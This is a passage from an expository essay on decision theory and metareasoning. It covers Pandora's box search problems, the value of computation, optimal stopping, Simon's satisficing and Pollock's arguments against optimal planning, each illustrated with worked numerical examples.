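An ordinary decision table does not show the order in which options are inspected. In their tutorial *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in which Pandora already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes.

| | Possible prizes | Average prize | Cost | Gain from opening only this box | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 14 or 0, equally likely | 7 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
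| Box 2 | 18 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 13 |

If she could open only one box, she should choose box 1. But because she can open both, she should start with box 2, even though its average prize is about half as large. Starting with box 2 is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. If she opens box 1 first and finds 14, she stops without learning whether box 2 holds 18. If she opens box 2 first and finds 18, she can ignore box 1 because it can't hold anything better.

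In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either or both of two new production processes but will use only one. The alpha process saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop. After allowing for interest, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the department should start with omega, because doing so is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

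The differences in these two examples are small, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases a searcher who looks only one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

A box's worst prizes don't affect its place in the order. If the 0 in box 2 were any lower, the box's reservation value would still be 13, because Pandora would never keep that prize. Spreading out the good prizes raises the reservation value. Weitzman concludes that boxes with unlikely but large prizes are often worth opening early, since they give her a chance to end the search at once.

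### Taking a box unopened

Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before she can keep what is inside, but people can often choose an option without inspecting it first. A student can enrol at a university without visiting it, and the guest can accept the lunch without phoning the railway.

Suppose Pandora can either take the box that holds 100 or 0 without opening it, which gives her 50 on average, or pay 10 to open it first.

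| Sure alternative | Take the sure alternative | Take the box unopened | Open the box, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | **50** | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | **60** |
| 90 | **90** | 50 | 85 |

Pandora should take the box unopened if her alternative is worth less than 20, open it if the alternative is worth between 20 and 80, and keep the alternative if it is worth more than 80. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) calls the lower limit the backup value. It is the value *b* at which the cost of opening the box, *c*, equals the average loss she avoids by being able to reject a prize *X* worth less than *b*, so *c* = E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)].

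Opening the box is most useful when the alternative is worth 50, the box's average. It then improves her choice by 25 before costs. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* that a buyer should never pay more than this maximum, E[max(*X* − μ, 0)], for a report on an option with average value μ, whatever she has found so far. In their example, two suppliers are each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10. If the first is worth 10, the buyer keeps it, and if it is worth 0, she takes the second without a report. A report on the second is useful only if the first is worth 5, and it is then worth 5/3.

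When there are several boxes, Pandora's alternative to any one of them depends on what she finds in the others. She therefore can't decide in advance whether to open it, so ranking boxes by a single number no longer works. Doval shows this with a student who has places at two schools. School A will be worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B will be worth 0 or 3, each with probability 0.5. Visiting either school lowers his payoff by 0.25.

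The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so by Weitzman's rule the student would visit A first. That plan is worth about 2.56, but visiting B first is worth about 2.63. If he finds that B is worth 0, he enrols at A without a visit, since A is certain to be better. If B is worth 3, he visits A in the hope that it is worth 5. When Doval adds a third school, C, the student visits it first, then goes next to B if C is worth 0 or to A if C is worth 1.5.

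Weitzman's rule still works in some cases, such as when all boxes cost the same to open and, for any two of them, the prizes in one have the same average as the prizes in the other but are more spread out.

### How hard it is to find the best strategy

Fu and colleagues proved that Pandora's best strategy needs at most two phases even when inspection is optional. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) proved the same result independently in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. Pandora first opens boxes in a fixed order, with a threshold for each. If she finds a prize above its box's threshold, she switches to Weitzman's rules for the remaining boxes. If she reaches the last box without finding one, she takes that box unopened, and it is the only box she would ever take that way. Doval's student, for example, opens B first, then takes A unopened if B is worth 0 and switches to Weitzman's rules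 if B is worth 3.

The hard part is finding the right order for the first phase. Fu and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a quick method. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They turn each number into a box and add two more boxes so that the best order reveals the most even split. Every box in the proof contains a prize of 0, 1/2 or 1, but if the only possible prizes are 0 and 1, Pandora can find the best strategy quickly.

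However, both papers give methods that achieve any chosen share of the best possible payoff short of 100 percent. The time these methods take grows moderately with the number of boxes but steeply as the share approaches 100 percent. A much simpler method is for her to pick the better of two strategies, following Weitzman's rules or taking the box with the highest average unopened, which earns at least half the best payoff. That is because the best payoff comes partly from cases where she takes an opened box, which contribute at most what Weitzman's rules would earn, and partly from cases where she takes an unopened one, which contribute at most the highest average.

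She can guarantee 80 percent of the best payoff by choosing at most one box in advance that she will never open, then following Weitzman's rules with that box's average prize as a fallback. Beyhaghi and Cai proved this for all prize distributions, extending an earlier result for finite ones. In Doval's example with two schools, the student would get almost 98 percent of the best payoff this way. So the hardness result is a weak reason for an agent to give up on working out which inspections are worth their cost, at least if it has to choose only one option.

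If Pandora may keep several prizes, the known guarantees are weaker. Chawla, Christou and Dang (2025), in *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap*, give a quick method that secures about 63 percent of the best payoff under a broad class of limits on which boxes she may keep together, up from about 58 percent for the best earlier quick method. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) covers problems in which the agent wants to minimize costs, and uses random choices to turn optional inspection into required inspection. Zhang and colleagues prove that pricing inspection reports to maximize the seller's revenue is NP-hard even if each option has only two possible values.

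### What Pandora has to know already

In all these problems, Pandora knows how likely each prize is and what it costs to open each box. Her decisions can be sensitive to both. Suppose she has a sure 70 and can pay 10 to open a box that contains 100 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The box's reservation value is 100 − 10/*p*, so she should open it only if *p* is above 1/3. If she believes *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.25, she will expect 75 from opening the box but get 67.5 on average, which is less than the sure 70. Opening it once won't show her the mistake, because both 100 and 0 are possible under either probability.

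Uncertain inspection costs are less of a problem. Weitzman points out that if they are independent of everything else, the chooser can use their averages, though she still has to know those averages.

*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers an agent that knows the inspection costs but has to learn the prize probabilities from experience. The agent faces the same kinds of boxes every round, with new prizes each time, and sees only the prizes in the boxes it opens. With *n* boxes and *T* rounds, its average loss per round from not knowing the probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*n*/*T*), so halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as many rounds.

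In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), an agent pays for repeated draws from a single unknown distribution. It uses the draws to calculate an upper limit on the reservation value and stops when its best draw exceeds that limit. To calculate the limit, it must know the distribution's family, such as the exponential distributions.

An agent may also learn about one option by inspecting another. Someone who finds that one restaurant on a street is expensive will expect the next to be expensive too. Weitzman thought that the best strategy could then be very complicated. Scully and Terenin describe a practical substitute for the best strategy when tuning a machine-learning system, where each test of a setting takes substantial resources and similar settings give similar results. The program updates its probabilities after each test and recalculates all the reservation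 values. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, this strategy matched or outperformed most other methods, though it isn't the best possible one.

The guest could estimate these numbers for a call to the railway, because she has some idea how often the line closes and how long a call takes. She has much less to go on for planning the journey. She would need a probability for each amount of trouble the trip might involve, and Savage's axioms rule out such uncertainty, as they rule out uncertainty about the digits of pi. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can hold even for someone who is only going to think, provided that her present probabilities equal the average of those she expects to have afterwards. But the theorem applies only to free information, and planning would take her half an hour.

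## Treating a step of thought as an act with a cost

To decide whether planning is worth half an hour, the guest could reason as she did about phoning the railway, but consider the conclusions she might reach instead of the answers the railway might give. Planning, unlike the call, would give her no new evidence. A logically omniscient agent would already know the cheapest way to make the trip, so it would spend no time planning.

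The theory therefore has to use the guest's current estimates, not the utilities that follow from everything she knows. Her estimate of an option is how good it seems to her after the thinking she has done so far. Further thought can raise or lower it, as with Good's dynamic probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a state of mind that would allow this, in which a person has several sets of probabilities, each for a different condition of choice. They assume that more "obvious" logical information becomes available to her as her attention shifts. She can then maximize expected utility without knowing every consequence of what she knows.

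Thinking can also change what the guest wants. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend Jeffrey's decision theory to people who refine their values, and prove a value-of-information theorem for this refinement. On their account, the guest could gain from working out how much she wants to see her friend, as well as from working out the route.

### The value of computation

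*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Good and J. E. Matheson with independently applying the value of information to thinking in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces Good's distinction between type I and type II rationality to 1952, earlier than the 1971 paper usually cited for it.

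The computer scientist Eric Horvitz (1987) took up the problem for medical software in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. He objects that the standard theory implicitly assumes enough computing power to find the best action. He divides the value of a calculation into the improvement it brings to the decision and the cost of the calculation itself. That cost includes delay and any trouble a physician has in understanding the program's advice.

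If the two parts simply add up, the value of a step of thought *S* is

VOC(*S*) = E[û(best act after *S*)] − û(best act now) − c(*S*),

where û is the agent's estimate of an act's utility, E is an average over the conclusions that *S* might lead to, and c(*S*) is the cost of the delay. VOC stands for value of computation.

Suppose the guest has another invitation, for Sunday. A day at home would be worth 10 to her. She thinks planning has a 0.3 chance of showing that the trip is worth 16 and a 0.7 chance of showing that it is worth 4.

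| | Trip worth 16 (probability 0.3) | Trip worth 4 (probability 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home without planning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go without planning | 16 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Plan, then choose | 16 | 10 | 11.8, minus the cost of planning |

Planning raises the expected result from 10 to 11.8, so she should plan only if it costs her less than 1.8. If planning takes half an hour of her evening and she values that time at 1, the value of computation is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

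She doesn't need the figure of 0.3 to be exact. If she would otherwise stay at home, planning gains her 6 when the trip is worth 16. If she would otherwise go, it saves her 6 when the trip is worth 4. So if planning costs 1, she should plan whenever she puts the chance that the trip is worth 16 between 1/6 and 5/6. Below 1/6 she should stay at home without planning, and above 5/6 she should go without planning.

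The guest should judge both choices by the estimates she will have after thinking. Suppose she is sure to stay at home whatever she works out, but expects thinking to raise her estimate of the day's value from 10 to 12. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one would credit the thinking with a gain of 2, although she would spend Sunday the same way. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) avoids this mistake by predicting the later estimates for both choices.

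### Predicting the result of one's own calculation

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for the possible results of its own calculation. Horvitz and colleagues describe a program that advises doctors about a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and the doctors don't put her on a ventilator, she may have a cardiac arrest. If they put her on one needlessly, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of a disease such as pneumonia.

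The program has to calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms and a large network of medical knowledge. The symptoms and the network already determine the answer, but the calculation may take too long. So the program also keeps a second kind of probability, for how likely each possible answer is to be the result of the full calculation. If it has to give advice at once, it uses the average of the possible answers.

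Suppose that using the ventilator is worth 80 whatever the patient's condition, while not using it is worth 100 if she isn't in respiratory failure and 0 if she is. The doctors should then use it if the probability of failure is above 0.2. The program's calculation of that probability is estimated to be equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.4. The average is 0.25, so for now the program recommends the ventilator, which is worth 80. If it finished and got 0.1, it would recommend against the ventilator, which would be worth 90. If it got 0.4, it would still recommend the ventilator, which would be worth 80. Finishing is therefore worth 85 on average, so the program should go on calculating only if the delay reduces the value by less than 5.

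If the program expected a result of either 0.22 or 0.28, it would recommend the ventilator in both cases, so it would gain nothing by finishing the calculation, even though the result was still uncertain.

### Ignoring thoughts that can't change the choice

A game-playing program can save a great deal of work by ignoring such calculations. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald's program keeps taking the search step with the highest expected benefit minus cost. When no step is worth its cost, it makes the move that looks best. Schut and Wooldridge later adapted this approach for Tileworld. In a chapter of their 1991 book, summarized in Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), Russell and Wefald simplify the problem further by assuming that the cost of thinking depends only on how long it takes.

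Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, refined the method for the board game Othello. He added tests for irrelevant positions, meaning those where no change in value could change which move looks best. His program played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that also skips some positions. Both used the same formula to judge positions. When alpha-beta searched six moves ahead, Russell's program won by six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta.

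Eight games are too few to show how much stronger the program was, but the difference in the number of positions examined is large. However, that number leaves out the work of choosing which position to examine next, which the program reduced by looking up many of the quantities in precomputed tables.

### When to stop

Many calculations give a better answer the longer they run, so the agent has to choose when to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, show that it should usually stop when another moment of thought would improve the decision by exactly as much as the delay costs. In one of their models, thinking for time *t* yields a share 1 − e^(−*kt*) of the value of a complete answer, and each unit of time costs *c*. The best time to stop is then

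*t** = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*.

If *k* is 0.1 per second and the cost of delay, *c*, is 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If *c* doubles to 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds. If *c* is 0.1 or more, it shouldn't start, because even the first moment of thought loses at least as much as it gains.

The rule assumes that the gain from each further moment of thought keeps shrinking. If the gain can rise again later, an agent that stops as soon as it falls below the cost may stop too early. Horvitz and Breese note that the agent may then have to compare several stopping times.

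### Two thoughts that are useful only together

The same problem arises when an agent judges each step as if it were the last it could take. Suppose the guest's Sunday trip needs an outward and a return connection, and she has to work out from the timetable whether each is possible. The trip is worth 18 if both are possible and 0 otherwise, and a day at home is still worth 10. She gives each connection a probability of 0.5, independently of the other, and checking one costs her 0.5.

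If she checks one connection and finds that it works, the trip is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9 to her, so she will still stay at home. Neither check alone can change her choice. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore value each check at −0.5 and stop thinking.

| | Average result | Average cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home without checking | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Check one connection, then choose | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
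| Check one, and the other only if the first works | 12 | 0.75 | 11.25 |

Russell and Wefald show that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program relied on it and still beat alpha-beta search.

Hay and colleagues remove the assumption by treating thinking as a sequence of decisions. At each point, the agent has the results of its computations so far. It can pay *c* for another computation, or stop and take the option with the highest estimate. A policy tells it which to do after every possible set of results, and the value of a policy is

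E[û(best act when it stops) − *cN*],

where *N* is the number of computations it performs.

The guest can find the best policy by working backwards. If the first connection works, checking the second is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 13.5, which is better than staying at home. The first check is therefore worth 0.5 × 13.5 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 11.25. *Learning to select computations* (2017) likewise defines the value of computation as the improvement from performing a step and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the steps.

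### What the best policy looks like

An agent that looks one step ahead to decide whether to keep thinking may stop too early, but it never continues when it should stop. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever such an agent would think further, the best policy would too.

They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the guest could learn about both connections for free, she would gain 2, so she should make no more than 2 / 0.5 = 4 checks on average. Her best policy averages 1.5 checks.

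In a particular case, though, an agent may be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time. Another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes, at a small cost each time. If that cost is low enough, the agent should continue as long as the numbers of simulated successes and failures differ by no more than one. Whenever they are equal, it has the same reason to continue as it had to start. Knowing the true rate would raise its chance of success by only 1/12 on average, but if the numbers stay close for long enough, the simulations will cost more than that. The agent can't recover what it has already spent, so it should consider only the costs and benefits of further simulation.

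The order in which an agent should think about its options can also depend on what other options are available. In Hay and colleagues' example, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the value of either option costs 0.2.

| Other option available | Examine the first option first | Examine the second option first |
|---|---|---|
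| None | **1.05** | 1.01 |
| One known to be worth 1 | 1.14 | **1.20** |

Weitzman's reservation values are 1.1 for the first option and 1.35 for the second, so his rule always starts with the second. This order is wrong when there is no third option, because the agent can then take the second option without examining it, as Doval's student could enrol at a school without visiting it. Agents can usually choose an option without thinking it through, so they can't rely on Weitzman's rule to decide what to think about.

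Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise. An agent following it considers any number of computations about one option, but treats its estimates of the others as fixed. The guest would find the right plan this way, since both connections concern the same trip. The agent can still miss computations about different options that are useful only together. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth 9.5 or 10.5, and another 8.2 or 9.8. Examining just one of them can't change the agent's choice of the first option, but examining both may show that the second is better.

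In simulations with 25 options, the blinkered policy did significantly better than the alternatives, including the one-step policy. Hay and colleagues also adapted the idea to a Go program that chose its moves by simulating games. The program's original method came from gambling problems, in which every trial of a bad option loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the original method simulated unpromising moves too rarely. On a small board, the new version won up to 64 percent of its games against the old one.

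### How hard it is to choose what to think about

Working backwards is easy with two connections, but as more are added, the number of possible sequences of thoughts soon becomes enormous. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that three versions of the problem are hard.

In the first, an agent divides a fixed amount of time among several problems and knows exactly how much it will gain from any amount of time on each. The example is a newspaper company that wants to improve its delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave. With five hours, it can save 2.5 by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third, so it can't build the six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the five-hour one. This allocation problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard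 but a proposed solution is quick to check. It becomes easy if each further hour on a problem gains less than the hour before, but many programs don't meet this condition because they need time to set up before they make any progress.

In the second version, the agent has to choose one option and can evaluate only some of them in the time it has. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all. It has five units of time for tests. It should test for silver first, which takes three units. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining two units to test for gold, the only metal worth more. Otherwise, it should test for copper, which is worth less than gold but much more likely to be there. Deciding what to test first is NP-hard in general, even if each option needs at most one test with two possible results.

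In the third version, the agent must identify its situation by asking a limited number of questions. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap must find out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon before it moves. The problem is NP-hard if the situation fully determines every answer. If some questions can have several answers in the same situation, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as finding the lowest-cost plan for a goal.

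These results concern the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. They also assume that the agent has a fixed amount of time and loses nothing by using all of it. The guest, however, loses something with every minute she uses, a problem Conitzer and Sandholm leave for future work.

Lin and colleagues study an agent whose thinking time counts against it while it plans a route to a goal. A Mars rover, for example, may have to decide whether to keep planning while a sandstorm approaches. At each moment, the rover can follow its current plan or run its planning program for another step. Lin and colleagues assume that the program always takes the same steps on the same problem, eventually finishes, and can recommend an action whenever the rover interrupts it.

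They prove that finding the best times to think takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end, so the extra time grows only moderately. This sounds more encouraging than Conitzer and Sandholm's results, but the rover has an easier choice because it decides only whether its program should continue, not which of many calculations to do.

The result also has limited practical use. The proof builds the metareasoning problem by running the planning program until it finishes, so the rover would have a complete plan before deciding whether to make one. The proof also assumes that the rover knows in advance what each step of its program will do. Even without these difficulties, metareasoning would take longer than the planning it controls, so the rover would have to decide how long to spend on it. Lin and colleagues point out that this leads to an infinite regress.

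### Approximating, learning and deciding in advance

Lin and colleagues therefore settle for a quick estimate. Their planning program keeps an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal by each available action, and lowers these limits as it plans. They assume that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. From this, the program estimates how likely a different action is to look best after one more round, and how much lower its cost would be. The estimate covers only one round ahead, but the program repeats it at every step.

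They tested the method on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where winds helped or hindered the agent on its way to the goal. On the simplest grid, it beat every rival strategy, including those with the best fixed amount of thinking. The method gained little on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from the goal while it thought. There, thinking for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was nearly the best possible strategy.

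Lin and colleagues also tried having the agent look several rounds ahead, as the example of the two connections suggests it should. The agent did worse, because it based each prediction on earlier predictions and the errors accumulated. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent can predict fairly well what its later thoughts will show.

An agent can improve these predictions by learning from earlier problems. Russell used statistics from Othello to predict how examining a position would change its value. Similarly, if the guest planned her last ten doubtful trips and found three worthwhile, she has a reason to use 0.3 as the probability for the next one.

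A designer can also do the metareasoning before the agent has to act. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) represents a strategy as a policy that assigns a computation to each belief state. Once the designer has found the policy, the agent only has to look up its next step. In some cases, the designer can find the best policy exactly. Suppose an agent must choose between an option whose value it knows and one whose success rate it considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it can simulate the second option. Hay and colleagues prove that it should never run more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each. If *c* is 0.001, the limit is 247, so a computer can easily work backwards from there to find the best policy.

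Horvitz and Breese's stopping formula also takes almost no time to apply. They use similar formulas to decide how long an agent should look for a faster way to solve a problem before starting to solve it. In one of their models, the agent should spend half its time on this search if the speed of the solution is proportional to the preparation time, so a rule that always keeps metareasoning short would be a mistake in that case.

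*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* goes further and proposes that designers choose the agent's whole program. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the intended environment. The program doesn't have to find the best sequence of thoughts for each decision, and it may contain no metareasoning. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. The designer has to search for the best program instead, and needs to know what kinds of problem the agent will face and how much delay will hurt its performance.

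## Settling for good enough, and the infinite regress argument

To choose the best amount of thought, an agent or its designer has to know roughly what more thought would reveal and how much time and effort it would take. People usually don't know this, as the economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He suggested that they set a standard, consider options one at a time, and take the first that meets it.

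### Simon's aspiration level

In Simon's simplest model, every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is the person's aspiration level. A man selling his house might be satisfied with $15,000 or more. He has to answer each offer before he sees the next, so he sells to the first buyer who offers at least $15,000.

This seller treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, which may seem irrational, but he rarely has to choose between them. If several buyers bid at once, he considers the highest bid, and he uses his aspiration level only to decide whether to wait for a higher one.

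The aspiration level also changes with experience. Simon's "vague principle" is that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, though a persistent seller may look for more buyers before he lowers his price.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000, and has to accept the third offer if he gets that far. If he knows this, he can work backwards. Waiting for the third week is worth $14,000 on average, so in the second week he should reject anything less. That makes an unsold house worth (14,000 + 14,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $15,333 at the start of the second week, so in the first week he should accept only $18,000. This plan gets him $16,222 on average.

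A seller who knows none of these numbers can pick a level and lower it by $2,000 after a week without a satisfactory offer.

| Level in week 1 | Level in week 2 | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | $11,000 | $15,778 |
| $17,000 | $15,000 | $16,222 |
| $19,000 | $17,000 | $15,333 |

If he starts at $17,000, or at any other level above $14,000 and up to $18,000, he does as well as the seller who calculated. If he starts at $19,000, he loses $889 on average because he turns down $18,000 in the first week.

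Simon showed that the best acceptance price for such a seller equals the average price the seller can expect if he keeps the house and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. But Simon notes that to calculate it, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about how likely each offer is in every later period.

A standard can also reduce the work of evaluating a single option. If the guest will accept any trip that costs under €40 and gets her home by eight, she can stop planning as soon as she finds one, without looking for the cheapest. Simon tried something similar on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position.

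Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum level for each of salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so she can choose even if her preferences are incomplete.

How much work a standard saves depends on how many options meet it. Suppose a program could always tell quickly whether any plan costs at most a given amount. It could then find the lowest cost quickly by testing different amounts. If prices were whole euros up to €1,000, ten well-chosen amounts would be enough. But finding the cheapest plan can be extremely hard, so checking whether any plan meets a demanding standard must sometimes be extremely hard too.

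### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Simon's argument is about what people know, but the philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that an agent with many goals usually has no best plan to find. He has in mind agents whose goals and information keep changing, such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet. (Pollock is not the computer scientist Pollack, who worked with Horty.)

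He first argues that an agent has to choose plans, because choosing the best single act can leave it with a worse result. Suppose it has a one-ton truck and wants to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Delivering each metal is worth 10, each trip lowers the total by 1, and carrying both metals at once lowers it by another 4 because of the risk to the springs. The best single act is the overloaded trip, which is worth 20 − 1 − 4 = 15, while a trip with one metal is worth 9, but two separate trips are worth 18 together.

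Plans cause a new difficulty, because an agent can always add to them. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. The plan for office 1 beats the plan for office 2. But adding a recharge to the office 2 plan makes it worth 13, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Adding a recharge to the office 1 plan makes that worth 15, and the robot can go on adding goals. If it may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it can hardly ever adopt one.

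Pollock argues that the robot shouldn't rule out combining recharging with the delivery just because they are unrelated. His reason is that the two truck journeys also have unrelated goals, and combining them was the right choice.

However, the ranking of the offices changes only when one plan includes recharging and the other doesn't. If both include it, or neither does, office 1 is better by 2. The example therefore shows that an agent should compare plans that cover the same goals, but it doesn't settle whether one of those plans is best.

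Pollock answers that only plans for the whole of the agent's remaining existence are certain to have the same scope, and no agent could construct the best of those. Even an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. For comparison, Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

But the number of situations is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the best plan, as another of Pollock's examples shows. A player faces 300 blocks, each with a button, and has 300 chances to push a button. Each push costs $2, and she earns $100 for every block that leaves the table. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. A push always removes an ordinary block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. Between pushes, she can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Pollock calculates that the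 player could reach more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, and none of the decision-theoretic planning programs he surveyed could solve the problem. Yet everyone he asked quickly saw that she should push each button once and never look.

We can prove them right in a few lines. The first push of a button removes its block with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. A block that survives a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. She has 300 pushes for 300 buttons, so looking can't help her, because repeating one button would mean giving up a $53 first push of another for an $8 repeat.

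The rover can't rely on such a proof, because it doesn't have a complete list of its options. Pollock adds that its reasoning may never end, so it will have to act before it can rule out a better plan. This is a stronger argument than the one about the offices. An agent that has no way of recognizing the best plan can't make finding it a condition for acting, even if one exists.

### Improving one master plan

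Pollock proposes that an agent keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and improve it piece by piece. He calls this locally global planning. The value of a change *C* to the master plan *M* is

MEV(*C*, *M*) = EV(*M* after *C*) − EV(*M*),

where EV is expected value and MEV stands for marginal expected value. The agent should make the change if this is positive. A change can add plans, remove them, or do both.

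This corrects a weakness of cost in context, which takes existing plans as fixed. In the earlier example, the traveller's flight is worth €25 before she pays to reach the airport. Her master plan, which includes the €20 van, is worth €5. She is invited to a lunch worth €40, but going would make her miss the van and take a €50 taxi.

| Change | Value of the new master plan | Marginal expected value |
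|---|---|---|
| Add the lunch and take a taxi | 25 + 40 − 50 = €15 | €10 |
| Replace the flight with the lunch | €40 | €35 |

Pollock's rule allows either change. If she adds the lunch first and later thinks of cancelling the flight, the rule requires her to cancel it, because that gains her another €25.

Pollock distinguishes his rule from satisficing. His agent accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, but replaces it when a better one turns up. A satisficer rejects a plan that falls below its standard and stays content with one that meets it. The contrast is weaker for Simon's own model, in which the standard falls after failures and rises after easy successes.

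Pollock's rule requires an agent to consider combinations of plans, and twenty candidate plans can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million. Pollock avoids most of this work by presuming that the value of two plans together is the sum of their separate values. The agent considers new plans one at a time, looks for signs that a plan interferes with others, and tries to repair any conflict. Pollock argues that plans can't be judged in isolation, but his agent starts by judging them that way and treats interactions as exceptions.

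One of his reasons for the presumption is that agents couldn't work out the value of combinations if values changed too often with context. That makes the presumption convenient but isn't evidence that it is true. The presumption is more likely to hold for plans that don't compete for the same time, money or battery power.

The method also looks mainly for plans that interfere with each other, so it can miss plans that are good only together. The traveller who could attend a lunch and take a call at the office would lower the value of her master plan by adding either one alone. Adding both would raise it, but she has to think of trying them together. Pollock hadn't built a program that works this way, and he says it remains to be seen whether an agent can detect interactions efficiently.

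He also leaves open how the agent should choose which change to consider next. It should start planning for a possible goal if the resulting plan is likely to be worth having, but he points out that it can't be certain of that until it has the plan.

### The regress argument

If the agent decides how to choose what to consider next, it also has to decide how to make that decision, and so on. This is the infinite regress that Lin, Kolobov and colleagues mentioned in connection with the Mars rover. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes the general problem that a theory of rational choice generates a regress of higher-order decision problems once it takes an agent's cognitive limits into account.

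In its strongest form, the argument has two premises:

1. An agent chooses rationally only if it has first chosen rationally how to make that choice, including how long to think about it.
2. Choosing how to make a choice is itself a choice.

The guest must therefore choose how long to think about the invitation before she can rationally answer it. Before that, she must choose how long to spend on that choice, and so on. Nobody can finish an endless series of decisions, so nobody ever chooses rationally.

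The conclusion follows, but there is little reason to accept the first premise. People often act sensibly without first deciding how to decide. Lin (2014) observes that in daily life we stop at some finite point, and takes the philosophical problem to be explaining why stopping there is rational.

A weaker claim holds even without the first premise. Every evaluation takes some time, so an agent that acts after a finite time must have relied on at least one rule, estimate or habit that it did not evaluate on that occasion. Rational choice is still possible, because what the agent relied on may be good, and the agent may examine it later. The guest might plan for half an hour tonight because she always does, then look back over the year's trips in January and decide that twenty minutes is enough.

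She may also be able to see that another level of thought isn't worthwhile. In the example of the Sunday trip, planning at once was worth 11.8 − 1 = 10.8 to her. If she could learn what the trip was worth without planning, she would get 11.8. Thinking about whether to plan can therefore gain her at most 1, and she should skip it if it would lose her more than that. But this calculation depends on her unexamined estimate that the trip has a 0.3 chance of being worthwhile.

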